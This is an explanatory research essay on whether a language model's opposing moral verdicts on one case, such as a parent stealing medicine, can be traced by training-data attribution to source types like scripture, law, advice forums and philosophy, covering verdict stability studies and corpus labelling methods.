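# Tracing a language model's contradictory moral verdicts to their sources in training data

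## What would it mean to trace a moral verdict to training data?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies train these models on enormous collections of writing, and people ask them moral questions, such as whether a lie was justified, whether to report a colleague, or what a grown child owes a parent. When people ask about the same act in two different ways, a model's first answer may be that the act is wrong and its second that it is permissible. Training data attribution, a family of methods for estimating how much each training text contributed to a model's behaviour, is a possible way to find out where the two answers came from.

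In an invented example, a parent has a dying child and cannot pay for the medicine that would save her, and the pharmacist has refused to provide it. One user describes this in the third person, like an exam question, and asks whether the parent may steal the medicine. The model answers that stealing it is wrong. Another user gives the same facts in the first person, as a plea for advice, and the model answers that taking the medicine is permissible. Each answer contains a *verdict*, a judgment that an act is right, wrong, permissible or blameworthy. Together they form a *verdict pair*, which is two opposing verdicts from one model on the same act under two different prompts.

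The model may have learned the two verdicts from different kinds of writing. The exam question reads like a catechism or a criminal law textbook, where theft counts as theft whatever the motive. The plea reads like a post on an advice forum, where strangers might well forgive a desperate parent. This explanation is plausible, but no published study appears to have traced opposing moral verdicts to different kinds of text.

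### How text becomes a verdict

A model's output depends on its parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it. Developers set most of their values in *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next word (strictly, the next token, which may be a fragment of a word). The training program then computes a loss, a number that is high when the model gave the actual next word a low probability. From the loss it computes a *gradient*, a list that gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. It then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats the process with the next batch of text.

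Training a model on the text "Thou shalt not steal" makes "steal" slightly more probable after "Thou shalt not". It also changes the model's predictions in many other contexts, because they use the same parameters. This is how a model can answer questions that nobody wrote down in advance, but it also makes tracing hard. Statutes, psalms and forum posts all change the same parameters, and the finished model contains no record of which document caused which change.

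A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers turn it into an assistant through *post-training*, in which they train it further on demonstrations of good answers, on people's preferences between answers, or on rewards. Both stages therefore shape the verdict a user reads. An answer of "permissible" might partly reflect a forum thread from pretraining and partly a rater's preference for compassionate replies. Most of the groundwork on tracing leaves out post-training. *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a research summary from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, covers experiments on pretrained models only and lists post-training as future work.

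### Causing an answer and agreeing with it

The word "attribution" has two meanings in this field, and confusing them makes it easy to get the medicine case wrong. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) separate the two in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. *Corroborative* attribution means finding text that supports the model's output, as a citation does. *Contributive* attribution means finding training text that helped produce the output. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) still use this distinction in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, which begins by restricting its argument to contributive attribution.

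Worledge and colleagues fit both into one definition. Let *z* be a piece of the model's output together with the prompt that produced it, and let *s* be a source from some collection *D*. An evaluator *v* assigns the pair a score, and the attribution set contains every pair whose score reaches a chosen cutoff α:

A = {(z, s) : v(z, s) ≥ α}

The meaning of a trace then depends on what *v* measures and what *D* contains. For corroboration, *v* compares the content of the output with that of the source, for example by testing whether the output appears word for word in the source, paraphrases it, or follows logically from it. *D* can be any collection of texts, including books that were not in the model's training data. Because the comparison uses only the output and not the model, another model with the same output would have the same corroborating sources.

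For contribution, *D* has to be the training data, and *v* has to compare the actual model with a counterfactual one trained on everything except *s*. Worledge and colleagues describe two ways to do this. The first is to measure how much the loss on the original output changes when *s* is removed. The second is to check whether the counterfactual model's output still supports the original claim. Their example is a model that gives the diameter of the moon as 3,475 kilometres. If removing a source changed the answer to "at least 3,000 kilometres", the source contributed, because the vaguer answer no longer supports the exact figure. If the answer became 3,475,000 metres, the source did not contribute in this sense, because the claim is the same in other units, although the loss could change in either case.

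Most existing methods work with the loss, which can change even when the moral verdict doesn't. A document might make "Stealing is wrong" less probable by making "Theft is immoral" more probable, which would raise the loss on the first sentence without changing the verdict. Checking whether the verdict flips avoids this problem but is too coarse for single documents. A model would almost certainly still condemn theft if one copy of the Ten Commandments were deleted from its web-scale training corpus. Anthropic's measurements may explain why. A small fraction of the training data carried most of the influence on a typical output, but the contribution of any one passage was much smaller than the information in a typical sentence. If moral verdicts behave the same way, a verdict has no single source, and one can only hope to find many sources of different weights with some recognisable composition.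 A sensible score would therefore measure how far many documents together shift the balance between "wrong" and "permissible".

A text can agree with a model's verdict without having contributed to it, and the reverse is also possible. An essay that defends the desperate parent agrees with "permissible", but it contributed nothing if the developers never used it. A forum thread in which readers forgive a man who drove without a licence to get his wife to hospital contains nothing about theft or medicine, so it supports neither verdict. It could still teach a model to judge a broken rule less harshly in an emergency. A philosophy paper might even contribute to the verdict that it attacks, if its author spends three pages setting out the case for the thief before rejecting it. Matlin and colleagues cite work that found something similar for factual outputs, where influential training examples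 supported an output without stating the fact, for instance by making a certain kind of answer more likely for a certain kind of question.

A researcher might search the corpus for condemnations of theft, find a great deal of scripture and conclude that scripture taught the model its verdict. That search answers only the corroborative question. The same mistake can occur in a study of influence. As Worledge and colleagues point out, some researchers first filter the training data by the words it shares with the prompt, then estimate influence only for the documents that remain. The filter tests whether a document is related to the prompt, so if it removes the thread about the unlicensed driver, the estimate will miss any influence that thread had.

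Even the contributive question requires a choice about how to change the corpus. Matlin and colleagues distinguish removing a document, giving it slightly more or less weight, and replacing one mixture of documents with another, and they warn that an estimate for one of these changes does not support conclusions about the others. The difference is large in the medicine case. A reader probably wants to know whether the model would still call the theft wrong if its training data had contained no scripture, but the methods that need less computation estimate how the verdict would shift if a passage of scripture had slightly more weight. The effect of the small change may predict the effect of the large one, but that needs separate evidence.

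### MacIntyre's fragments

The idea that contradictory moral judgments come from different textual sources is older than language models. Its best-known version is in *After Virtue* (1981), by the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. MacIntyre opens the book by imagining that mobs destroy the laboratories and a government abolishes science teaching. Generations later, people try to revive science from charred pages and half-remembered theories. They use the old words and argue over rival theories, but they have lost the context in which the words made sense and cannot settle the arguments. MacIntyre hypothesizes that modern moral language is in the same condition, and that when people speak of rights, duty, desert and the sanctity of life, they are using fragments of older schemes of thought that once justified these ideas.

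Meléndez, in *Macintyre's After Virtue and the Disagreement about Disagreement*, points to an analogy later in *After Virtue* that is perhaps clearer than the ruined science. The taboo rules of Polynesia made sense given certain background beliefs. Once people forgot those beliefs, the rules seemed arbitrary, and nobody could explain why anyone should obey them. MacIntyre argues that the basic concepts of modern morality survive in much the same way.

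His second chapter applies this to three public disputes. On abortion, he presents three arguments. The first is that a woman has rights over her own body, and the embryo is at first part of that body, so the decision is hers. The second is that nobody can will that his own mother had aborted him, so nobody can consistently claim a right to life and deny it to others. The third is that murder is the taking of innocent life and an embryo is an innocent individual, so abortion is murder. MacIntyre traces the first argument's talk of rights to John Locke, the second's demand for consistency to Immanuel Kant, and the third's appeal to moral law to Thomas Aquinas. He treats war the same way, tracing the just-war argument to Aristotle and the case for deterrence to Machiavelli. On medical care and schooling, the argument for equal access draws on Rousseau and the British idealist T. H. Green, while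 the argument for leaving doctors and patients free to contract comes from Adam Smith. The medicine case could almost belong to this last dispute, since it sets a child's need against a pharmacist's freedom to sell or refuse.

Each argument is valid or can be made valid with a small repair, but the premises rest on concepts so different that no common standard exists for weighing them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Philosophy of Alasdair MacIntyre* gives a simpler version of the abortion dispute, with a particular reading of Christian ethics on one side and conceptions of privacy or rights on the other. It also reports MacIntyre's view that the deadlock can occur within one person, which matters more for language models because a single speaker can hold several of the fragments at once. Someone who has no reasons that would settle the matter for an opponent has none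 that would settle it for himself either.

Philosophers dispute the thesis. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that moral debates never end because reasonable people hold many different conceptions of a good life, not because moral language was damaged. Meléndez observes that radical moral disagreement also divided Athens in the fifth century BC, long before the Enlightenment that MacIntyre blames for the damage, so MacIntyre's real complaint must be that modern disagreement is *insoluble*. Neither objection much affects the use of the idea here, because a claim about language models doesn't depend on the story of decline. It needs only the descriptive part of the thesis, that modern writing contains arguments of different origins whose premises conflict.

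### The claim about models, and what a test requires

Applied to a language model, the thesis becomes the causal hypothesis that the model gives opposing verdicts on the medicine case because it learned each verdict mainly from a different *source type*, and that the prompt's wording determines which learned pattern prevails. A source type is a kind of training text defined by its origin and genre, and the types at issue are scripture, law, advice forums and academic philosophy.

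This hypothesis resembles MacIntyre's claim, but it sorts documents by genre, whereas he sorts arguments by the ancestry of their concepts. If he is right about modern speech, a single forum post may well mix Locke's idea of rights with Christian mercy. A model could then have learned fragmented morality from forums alone, and its two verdicts would not trace to different genres. Other explanations also don't require different sources. The model might have learned both verdicts from one body of text that applies them in different circumstances, or post-training might have rewarded sympathy toward users who describe their own distress.

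Researchers can test the claim only if they can tell the source types apart and measure influence.

None of these document types is consistent about theft. Exodus forbids stealing, but Proverbs says that people do not despise a thief who steals because he is hungry, although he must repay. Criminal codes punish theft, but many legal systems also recognise a narrow defence of necessity. A researcher therefore cannot infer a document's contribution from its genre, or its genre from the verdict it favours. The types also differ in vocabulary and form, and Matlin and colleagues caution that a text's structure, the identity of its source and the words it shares with the query can all drive the same score. In the medicine case, the plea for advice sounds like a forum post, so forum text might score highly because it taught the model how to reply to a person in distress, even if it had little effect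 on whether the reply permits the theft. Separating these two effects requires prompts beyond the original pair, including pleas that the model answers with "wrong" and exam questions that it answers with "permissible".

In principle, one could measure scripture's influence by retraining the model without it and asking the question again. Doing this repeatedly for different portions of the data is prohibitively expensive for large models, as Anthropic's researchers note, so the practical candidate is the influence function, which estimates a training example's effect from gradients without retraining. Influence functions score single documents, but the hypothesis concerns whole genres. Documents can duplicate or depend on one another, and Matlin and colleagues stress that the sum of document scores does not equal the effect of the group. They also stress that broad categories can hide opposing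 effects. If half the relevant scripture pushed the model toward "wrong" and half toward "permissible", the total for scripture would be near zero. A researcher who looked only at totals would conclude that scripture hardly mattered, even though removing the half that condemns theft might change the verdict.

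## Which contradictory verdicts are stable enough to trace?

Suppose a user sends the medicine case to a model twice in the same words, and the model answers "wrong" the first time and "permissible" the second. The model's parameters and training data were the same both times. The model assigned some probability to each verdict, and a random draw determined which one appeared.

Before tracing contradictory verdicts to training data, a researcher has to set aside those that change from one sample to the next, because attribution needs a verdict that the model reproduces. If a model gives opposite verdicts when the same prompt is sampled twice, an influence function would still rank the training documents for each answer. Scripture might appear near the top of one list and forum threads near the top of the other, and a researcher could mistake that difference for the source of the contradiction.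 Neither list would explain why the model gave one verdict the first time and the other the second, since that was due to random sampling.

A model may waver because its training texts are evenly divided, in which case discarding its unstable verdicts would remove some of the sharpest conflicts in the data. Researchers could still look for the documents that make "wrong" more probable for a single wavering prompt, but they need verdicts that depend on the prompt's wording to test the hypothesis about source types.

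### Chance and wording

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) measured how much wording matters beyond chance. They used 2,939 dilemmas from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and strangers judge who was at fault. Four models each judged every original post three times, choosing whether to blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or to ask for more information. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then wrote eleven altered versions of each post, and the four models judged each version once, which gave 129,156 judgments, not counting those on the originals. A verdict counted as flipped if it differed from the model's majority verdict on the original post.

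| Model | Original post: three runs not unanimous | Flipped by surface edits | Flipped by persuasion | Flipped by viewpoint rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 10.8% | 24.3% |

Surface edits removed a background sentence, changed a trivial detail or added a remark about something like the weather. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the resulting flips as noise, because the flip rate of 7.5% lies within the 4 to 13% range in which the models disagreed with themselves. That range slightly overstates how many flips chance alone should produce, because a post counts towards self-disagreement if any of three runs differed, whereas a flip compares one run with a majority. Even so, GPT-4.1's flip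 rate was higher than its self-disagreement rate. Trivial edits probably do change some verdicts, though not many.

The viewpoint rewrites had a much larger effect, but its cause is unclear. The third-person versions flipped 27.3% of verdicts and the first-person versions 21.3%. The original posts were normally in the first person already, so the first-person rewrite hardly changed the viewpoint. However, Gemini also removed every reference to Reddit and its slang, and answer labels such as "At_Fault" replaced the forum's own acronyms. Most of the "viewpoint" effect may therefore come from the missing forum language or the new labels. If forum language makes a model judge as forum users do, that gives the source hypothesis some support, but a flip caused by new labels is only an artefact of the questionnaire.

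The persuasion edits are closer to what tracing requires, because they generally changed a single sentence. In one post, a man asks whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's decision to drink tea, since caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models blamed no one. The edit replaced his closing question with a statement that he didn't think he had done anything wrong, and three of the four models then blamed him. But "no one at fault" was the verdict that flipped most often in the study, at 54.0%, compared with 8.9% for verdicts that blamed the other party. Verdicts were also roughly twice as likely to flip on posts where a model's repeated answers varied widely as on posts where they were nearly unanimous. Anyone who collects flips without repeating the original prompt will therefore include many verdicts that were already unstable before the edit.

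Only 58% of the flips are contradictions in the sense needed here, meaning that the model changed its verdict on whether the narrator was at fault. In the other 42%, it moved between blaming the narrator and blaming everyone, or between blaming the other party and blaming no one, so its verdict on the narrator stayed the same.

Verdicts also depended on how the models were instructed. On a sample of 1,200 original and altered posts, van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for the explanation before the verdict, moved the instructions into the system prompt (standing directions that precede the user's message), or supplied the post with no instructions. Only 35.7% of the combinations of model and scenario gave the same verdict under all three protocols. That figure appears to include verdicts that a classifier inferred from the free-form advice the models wrote when they had no instructions. In a small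 validation sample, the classifier matched one human rater on 47.5% of answers and the other on 55.9%, so classifier errors probably account for some of the disagreement. When all the protocols demanded an explicit verdict, each model gave the same one throughout in 59 to 68% of cases, so about a third of the verdicts or more still depended on the order or position of the instructions.

### Contradictory reasons and contradictory verdicts

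*Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) reports a higher figure from a test for contradictions within a single school of ethics. The researchers wrote four scenarios and nine prompts for each: three in the language of deontology (which judges acts by rules and duties), three in the language of utilitarianism (which judges them by outcomes) and three in the language of virtue ethics (which looks to the agent's character). Three small models (7 to 20 billion parameters) answered every prompt once. Gemini-based agents and human annotators translated the answers into modal logic, a formal language with symbols for what is necessary, possible, obligatory or permitted. The researchers then took the three answers a model gave to a scenario's prompts for one school and compared them pair by pair.

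Seven of nine pairs of answers (78%) were contradictory in one condition, the deontological prompts about lying to a dying mother with dementia who keeps asking for her dead husband. Across all four scenarios, the deontological rate was 25%, and the other two schools had lower rates.

It also matters what counted as a contradiction. In the worked example for the dementia case, two answers from Llama-3.1-8B become, in part,

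M ↔ B and M ↔ O(W ∧ L)

Here M is the moral correctness of the choice, B means that motives and consequences form its basis, and O marks an obligation, in this case to weigh honesty against harm (W) and to consider long-term consequences (L). Together the formulas imply B ↔ O(W ∧ L). Both formulas could be true, so they are not a logical contradiction, which requires a statement and its negation. Neither answer calls the lie wrong. Nokhiz and colleagues still count this as a conflict because one side of the equivalence describes a basis for deciding and the other states a duty.

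The library example is closer to a verdict pair. In one answer, the model said that equal funding for small branches was obligatory, and in another it said that favouring the busy branches might be justifiable. But the first prompt emphasised the benefits to rural readers and the second included a warning that busy branches would be overwhelmed, so the prompts differed in the reasons they gave as well as in their wording. Each model also answered each prompt only once, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of framing from chance. The 78% figure is evidence that small models produce unstable moral reasoning, but we can infer little from it about how many repeatable verdict pairs exist.

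### Steadier models

Newer and larger models seem to give more consistent verdicts. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) compared five frontier families (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B) in an instant mode and in a thinking mode, where the model reasons before answering. Every family scored between 0.90 and 1.00 for consistency on paraphrased scenarios in both modes. But the test contained only ten pairs of paraphrases, and Madur estimates the uncertainty on each score at about ±0.20.

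The result may not conflict with the Reddit study. Across all families and both modes, six of Madur's hundred comparisons flipped, close to the 7.5% for surface edits. Madur reworded the scenarios but kept the same form of question and answer options, and did not test the larger changes of presentation that flipped a quarter of the verdicts on Reddit posts. The models also chose between two verdicts instead of five, so they had fewer ways to change their answer. Some of the scenarios were textbook cases, and Madur notes that these were almost certainly in the models' training data.

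Turning on thinking mode flipped 1 to 9% of verdicts, but it changed the ethical theory that a model gave as the basis for its verdict in 9 to 19% of scenarios. Stated reasons therefore seem less stable than verdicts. Researchers should probably trace the verdict rather than the stated reason, and keep the thinking mode fixed.

A model can also become steadier in one respect and less steady in another. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Gemma model on 156 dilemmas from classic novels. The model wrote several arguments about each dilemma, compared them in pairs, and received a reward for those it judged better. Reversing the order of the two options flipped its verdict in 14.3% of ambiguous scenarios before this training and 6.6% afterwards. On a separate set of advice posts, however, the trained model accepted the user's framing more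 often (7.5% of posts, up from 5.2%). It also still sided with the narrator in both tellings of the same conflict in 44.0% of cases, compared with 45.3% before.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained each version of the model only once, so the exact sizes of these changes are uncertain. Still, many verdicts that depend on who is speaking would have passed a test that only reverses the options. That dependence isn't necessarily a problem for tracing, because a model that reliably sides with whoever is narrating will predictably give opposing verdicts on the same conflict.

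### Selecting a verdict pair

These results suggest that a verdict pair is worth tracing if the model repeats each verdict when given the same prompt again, keeps it when the prompt is paraphrased, and reverses it in response to one identifiable change. The researcher has to check this on the same model whose training data she will search. In the Reddit study, any two of the four models agreed on only 63 to 77% of verdicts, so a pair found in one model may not exist in another.

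Three samples are too few to show that a verdict is repeatable. A model that answers "wrong" 80% of the time will give three "wrong" answers in a row about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), but twenty in a row only about 1% of the time. The sampling temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less probable words, also needs to be well above zero. At zero the model always picks the most probable word, so a preference of 51 to 49 can produce the same verdict every time. The medicine pair would pass if all twenty answers to the exam question were "wrong" and all twenty answers to the plea were "permissible". If the plea produced twelve "permissible" and eight "wrong", the pair would fail because the second verdict would not be repeatable, even though the wording had an effect.

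Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, use a procedure that a researcher could adapt. They put each scenario to a model 60 times, in three forms of question, two orders of the options and ten repeats, and average the answers to estimate the probability p that the model chooses the rule-breaking act. For the medicine case, the effect of the framing would then be

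shift = p(steal | plea) − p(steal | exam question)

A verdict flips when p, the probability that the model gives it, crosses 0.5, but a move from 0.05 to 0.95 is a good target for tracing, unlike a move from 0.48 to 0.55. When Sauter and Schirmer added morally relevant context to dilemmas, most of the average shifts across 22 models were between 5 and 15 percentage points. If framing effects are similar in size, verdict pairs with large shifts will be uncommon, and a researcher may have to screen many dilemmas to find a few.

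The verdicts in the medicine pair should also survive paraphrase. Neither should change if someone reorders the facts or replaces "pharmacist" with "chemist". The verb needs more care, because the exam question asks whether the parent may *steal* the medicine, while the model's answer to the plea speaks of *taking* it. If the model also answered "permissible" when the exam question said "take without paying", the original contrast would fail, because the verdict would depend on the loaded word "steal" rather than on the difference between an exam and a plea. The two versions of the exam question might then form a better pair.

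The medicine pair, as first described, clearly fails the requirement of one identifiable change. Its two prompts differ in grammatical person, in tone and in whether the user wants advice, and any of these differences could have reversed the verdict. This can be fixed by adding the two missing combinations, an exam question about what "I" may do and a plea from a friend on the parent's behalf. If both first-person prompts receive "permissible" and both third-person prompts receive "wrong", the relevant change is grammatical person. If both pleas receive "permissible", whether the parent or the friend is writing, the relevant change is the request for advice.

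The facts also have to stay the same. Sauter and Schirmer observe that a law-abiding person might refuse to smuggle an illegal medicine for a stranger and yet do it for their own child. A model that gives different verdicts on those two cases hasn't contradicted itself, because the acts differ. The same would be true if the exam question concerned a neighbour's child and the plea concerned the speaker's own. Vivid suffering is a subtler problem, since a realistic plea might well mention that the child is screaming in pain. In the same study, such descriptions shifted both models and 132 survey respondents towards breaking the rule. The plea would therefore count as the same case only if it contained no suffering that the exam question left out.

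## Can a training corpus be sorted into scripture, law, advice forums and philosophy?

A researcher who has found a stable verdict pair then needs the text that the model trained on, which few developers publish. Many release a model's weights, the trained values of its parameters, so that anyone can run the model. *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) excludes models with public weights and private corpora because outsiders can't score their training documents. All four models in the Reddit study have private corpora, so outsiders cannot trace the flips that van Nuenen and Sachdeva counted. They have to look for verdict pairs in a model with a public corpus.

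### Models with a public corpus

Matlin and colleagues chose Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe how they built the models. They also released the data for every stage of training and intermediate copies of the models. The pretraining corpus, Dolma 3 Mix, contains 5.93 trillion tokens. Web pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive, supply 76.1% of the tokens, and academic PDFs supply 13.6%. Most of the rest is code and mathematics.

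The list of sources has no entry for scripture, law or forums, so any such text is among the web pages and PDFs. Nearly all of it is in English, because Ettinger and colleagues filtered out other languages. The Quran and the Talmud therefore appear mainly in translation, quotation and commentary.

Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) describe a corpus that is easier to sort in *Common Corpus*. They gathered about 2 trillion tokens of public-domain and openly licensed text, in many languages, from known collections. Each document's record names its collection and, where known, its title, date and creator, so a researcher could find a Bible translation by its title. But the two models they trained on it have only 350 million and 1.2 billion parameters. The larger one scored 54.1% on a multilingual test of picking the more plausible of two causes or effects, where guessing would score 50%.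 A model this weak is unlikely to weigh the facts of a moral case, so Common Corpus is more useful as an example of labelling than for tracing contradictory verdicts.

Ettinger and colleagues name Marin, Apertus and K2-V2 as other fully open models. Matlin and colleagues add Pythia and the models trained on Common Pile, a corpus of openly licensed English text. If Olmo 3 and one of these models gave the same pair of verdicts, a researcher could trace the pair separately through two different corpora.

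### Labels from addresses, collections and classifiers

The simplest label is the web address. A page from a site that hosts only Bible translations is scripture, and a page from r/AmItheAsshole is advice. This works for large sites with a single purpose, but the web has too many small sites to label this way. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) reports 18,500 sites with more than a thousand pages each and 14.7 million with fewer in a 200-billion-token sample of Common Crawl. Large sites can also mix source types. Stack Exchange, for example, hosts separate communities for questions about programming, parenting, philosophy and Judaism.

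Labeling documents by the collection they came from depends on what the collectors meant by its name. Common Corpus has a section called Legal Commons, but more than half of the section's tokens come from the United States Patent and Trademark Office. Two collections of American court records supply about 36 billion tokens, or 1.8% of the whole corpus. A researcher who treated Legal Commons as "law" when tracing a model's verdict on theft would mostly be testing the influence of patent documents. None of the corpus's six main divisions is for scripture or philosophy.

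The remaining option is a classifier, a program that assigns each document to a category from its text. Wettig and colleagues built one called WebOrganizer, which gives every web page one of 24 topics (what it is about) and one of 24 formats (its style, purpose and venue), for 576 possible combinations. The researchers wrote the category definitions, had language models label sample pages, and trained two small classifiers to reproduce those labels. The percentages in the table below are each category's share of the tokens in their web sample.

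| Source type | Nearest topic | Nearest format | Poor fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripture | Religion (4.8%) | None | The topic covers all religious and spiritual writing |
| Law | Crime & Law (3.1%) | None | Legal Notices (0.6%) means terms of service and privacy policies; law-making falls under Politics |
| Advice forums | Social Life (4.8%) | Comment Section (8.3%) or Q&A Forum (0.8%) | Both formats cover every subject, including software |
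| Academic philosophy | Literature (4.9%) | Academic Writing (2.7%) | The topic also covers linguistics and literary criticism |

Advice forums fit best, because a discussion page about family or friends has a suitable topic and format, though the plea in the medicine case might receive the topic Health or Crime & Law. Academic philosophy has a usable combination of topic and format, but shares it with the other humanities. Scripture and law have topics but no formats. For instance, a court hearing transcript belongs under Audio Transcript, but no format is defined for the judge's written opinion. A chapter of Exodus would have to go under something like Creative Writing or Knowledge Article, and the classifier might not choose the same format for every chapter.

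Ettinger and colleagues sorted Dolma 3's web pages and PDFs by topic only, using a faster classifier that they trained to imitate WebOrganizer's. Matlin and colleagues later applied both labels to the web pages and PDFs, about 87% of the unique documents, to add up influence scores by category. They left out the code, mathematics, preprints and Wikipedia because the scheme wasn't designed for them. The project's website, HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara*, links to samples of up to 100,000 documents per combination and to a tool for browsing the corpus. A researcher studying the four source types could start by relabeling those samples.

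### How much of each source type there is

None of these corpus descriptions reports a share for scripture or academic philosophy. Scripture must be a small part of the 4.8% of web text about religion. An English Bible has roughly 800,000 words, or perhaps a million tokens, while the religious text in the web sample totals 9.6 billion tokens. That is the length of nearly ten thousand Bibles, and Wettig and colleagues had already removed duplicates from the sample. Most of the religious text is presumably sermons, devotional blogs, church news and argument about religion.

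For the other types, the joint labels in Dolma 3 set a rough upper limit on their share of the tokens. Matlin and colleagues list the twenty largest combinations of topic and format, the smallest of which has 0.75% of the tokens. None of the twenty includes Social Life, Religion or Crime & Law, and the only one with Literature is creative writing. Any combination that might contain forum advice about personal life therefore has less than 0.75%, and so does any that might contain academic writing in the humanities, of which philosophy is only a part.

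These shares differ between corpora because developers filter web text for quality, and different filters favour different genres. In Wettig and colleagues' experiments, a filter that selects educational pages raised the share of religious text from 4.8% to 8.1% and cut comment sections from 8.3% to 4.4%. A second filter instead raised comment sections to 12.4%. Dolma 3's quality classifier is built like the second filter, and its examples of good text include answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. Olmo 3's training data may therefore contain a higher share of forum text than the raw web does.

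### Documents that belong to several types or none

Suppose a woman writes to an advice forum that her brother took insulin from the clinic where he works to give to a neighbour who couldn't afford it. One reply quotes "Thou shalt not steal", and another cites the verse from Proverbs about the hungry thief. Under WebOrganizer's instructions, a page is labelled with its single most prominent category, so this one would probably be a Comment Section about Social Life or Health, and the label would not record the scripture. If the page made a model more likely to call the brother's act wrong, an analysis based on these labels would attribute that influence to forums, even though the quoted commandment came from Exodus.

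It seems better to label the page by where it appeared and add a second mark for quoted scripture than to split it into passages and label only the quotation as scripture. The reply applies the commandment to a particular brother and a particular neighbour, which a plain copy of Exodus doesn't do, and a model may have learned from that application. Software can find exact quotations by comparing the page with standard translations, although it will miss loose paraphrases. The researcher can then check whether forum pages with scripture have a different influence from those without it.

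Court opinions raise a similar problem. In the English case of *Regina v Dudley and Stephens* (1884), the court held that two shipwrecked sailors who had killed and eaten the cabin boy were guilty of murder. Lord Coleridge's opinion cites legal authorities, but much of it is moral argument. He asks who could judge the comparative value of lives, appeals to the example of Christ, and reasons that if extreme hunger doesn't justify theft, it can hardly justify murder. That last argument bears directly on the medicine case. The opinion could be classified as law, philosophy or religion.

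The opinion counts as law because source types are defined by origin and genre, and a judge wrote it to decide a case. But if legal text strongly influences the verdict "wrong", the cause may be the philosophy and theology that judges put into their opinions, and the label alone cannot separate these from the legal rules. A classifier might also apply the definition inconsistently, labeling the same opinion as legal on a court's website and as academic writing in a lecturer's course reader.

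Removing duplicates changes how much of each type of text a model trains on and where that text appears. Many websites carry the King James text of the Ten Commandments. For Dolma 3, Ettinger and colleagues removed exact copies of web pages, which eliminated 67% of pages, and then near-copies, which eliminated 23% of the remainder. They then deleted repeated passages of 500 bytes or more within the remaining pages, keeping at least one occurrence of each. The full text of the commandments is longer than that, so this step could delete it from a sermon but leave the commentary. "Thou shalt not steal" alone is far too short to be affected. Short quotations in other people's writing may therefore make up a larger share of the scripture in Dolma 3 than of the scripture on the open web.

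After removing duplicates, the developers repeated the web pages that their quality classifier rated highest, up to seven times. The finished mix contains 3.87 billion documents, but Matlin and colleagues count about 1.26 billion unique ones, so each appears about three times on average. A count of unique documents can therefore misstate a source type's share of the training, so the labels need to record how often each document was used.

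Text written by a language model is harder still to place. About 58% of the 100 billion tokens in Olmo 3's midtraining, a shorter stage after the main pretraining run, are synthetic. They include 5.9 billion tokens of questions and answers that a model generated from Reddit threads. The threads may not include any moral advice, but suppose one was about a parent who took medicine for a sick child, and most users forgave her. The synthetic version might ask whether the parent acted wrongly and give "no" as the answer, which would present a forum's opinion in the form of an exam. Filing this text under either forums or exams would bias the result for a verdict pair that contrasts an exam question with a plea for advice. It needs its own label, with the original source noted where the developers recorded it.

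Any reasonable rule would sort both John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism* and Immanuel Kant's *The Metaphysics of Morals* into philosophy, but they differ about theft, as Exodus and Proverbs do. Mill writes that saving a life may make it a duty to steal the necessary medicine. Kant holds that no necessity can make a wrong act lawful, even where punishing it would be pointless.

A researcher could divide each source type by the verdict its documents favour, so that opposing effects do not cancel out in the total. She could then test whether condemnations in legal text influence the exam answer more than condemnations in forum posts do. If she sorted the documents by verdict alone, she would probably find that text condemning theft taught the model to condemn theft, which is close to trivial and would not help her compare scripture, law, forums and philosophy.

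### What a usable labelling needs

The researcher should write down her rule for mixed documents before computing any influence scores. Otherwise she could move Lord Coleridge's opinion from law to philosophy after seeing which choice gives the tidier result. A workable rule assigns each document one main type, based on who produced it and why, and adds marks for quoted scripture, synthetic origin and the number of repetitions. If leaving out documents with these marks changes the conclusion, the conclusion depends on the rule.

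A researcher sorting a corpus also needs to measure the error rate against human judgment. WebOrganizer's classifiers matched a large language model's labels on 93.5% of pages for topic and 91.8% for format. These figures cover only the pages where the large model was at least 75% confident, which excludes 14% of pages for topic and 21% for format. Mixed documents are probably common among the excluded pages. The figures also measure agreement with another model, which may share the classifiers' mistakes.

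High overall accuracy can hide a very poor label for a rare type. Suppose one page in a thousand is academic philosophy, and a classifier finds 90% of those pages while wrongly adding the label to 0.5% of all others. In a million pages it would correctly label 900 and wrongly label 4,995:

900 / (900 + 4,995) ≈ 15%

The classifier would be right about more than 99% of all pages, yet 85% of the pages in its philosophy category would be something else. The useful measure is therefore the share of correct labels within each type. People can estimate that share to within about five percentage points by reading 400 random documents from each type. They should also note which types the classifier confuses. Mistaking recipes for philosophy would mostly add noise, but mistaking religious forum posts for scripture could create or hide the pattern the researcher is looking for.

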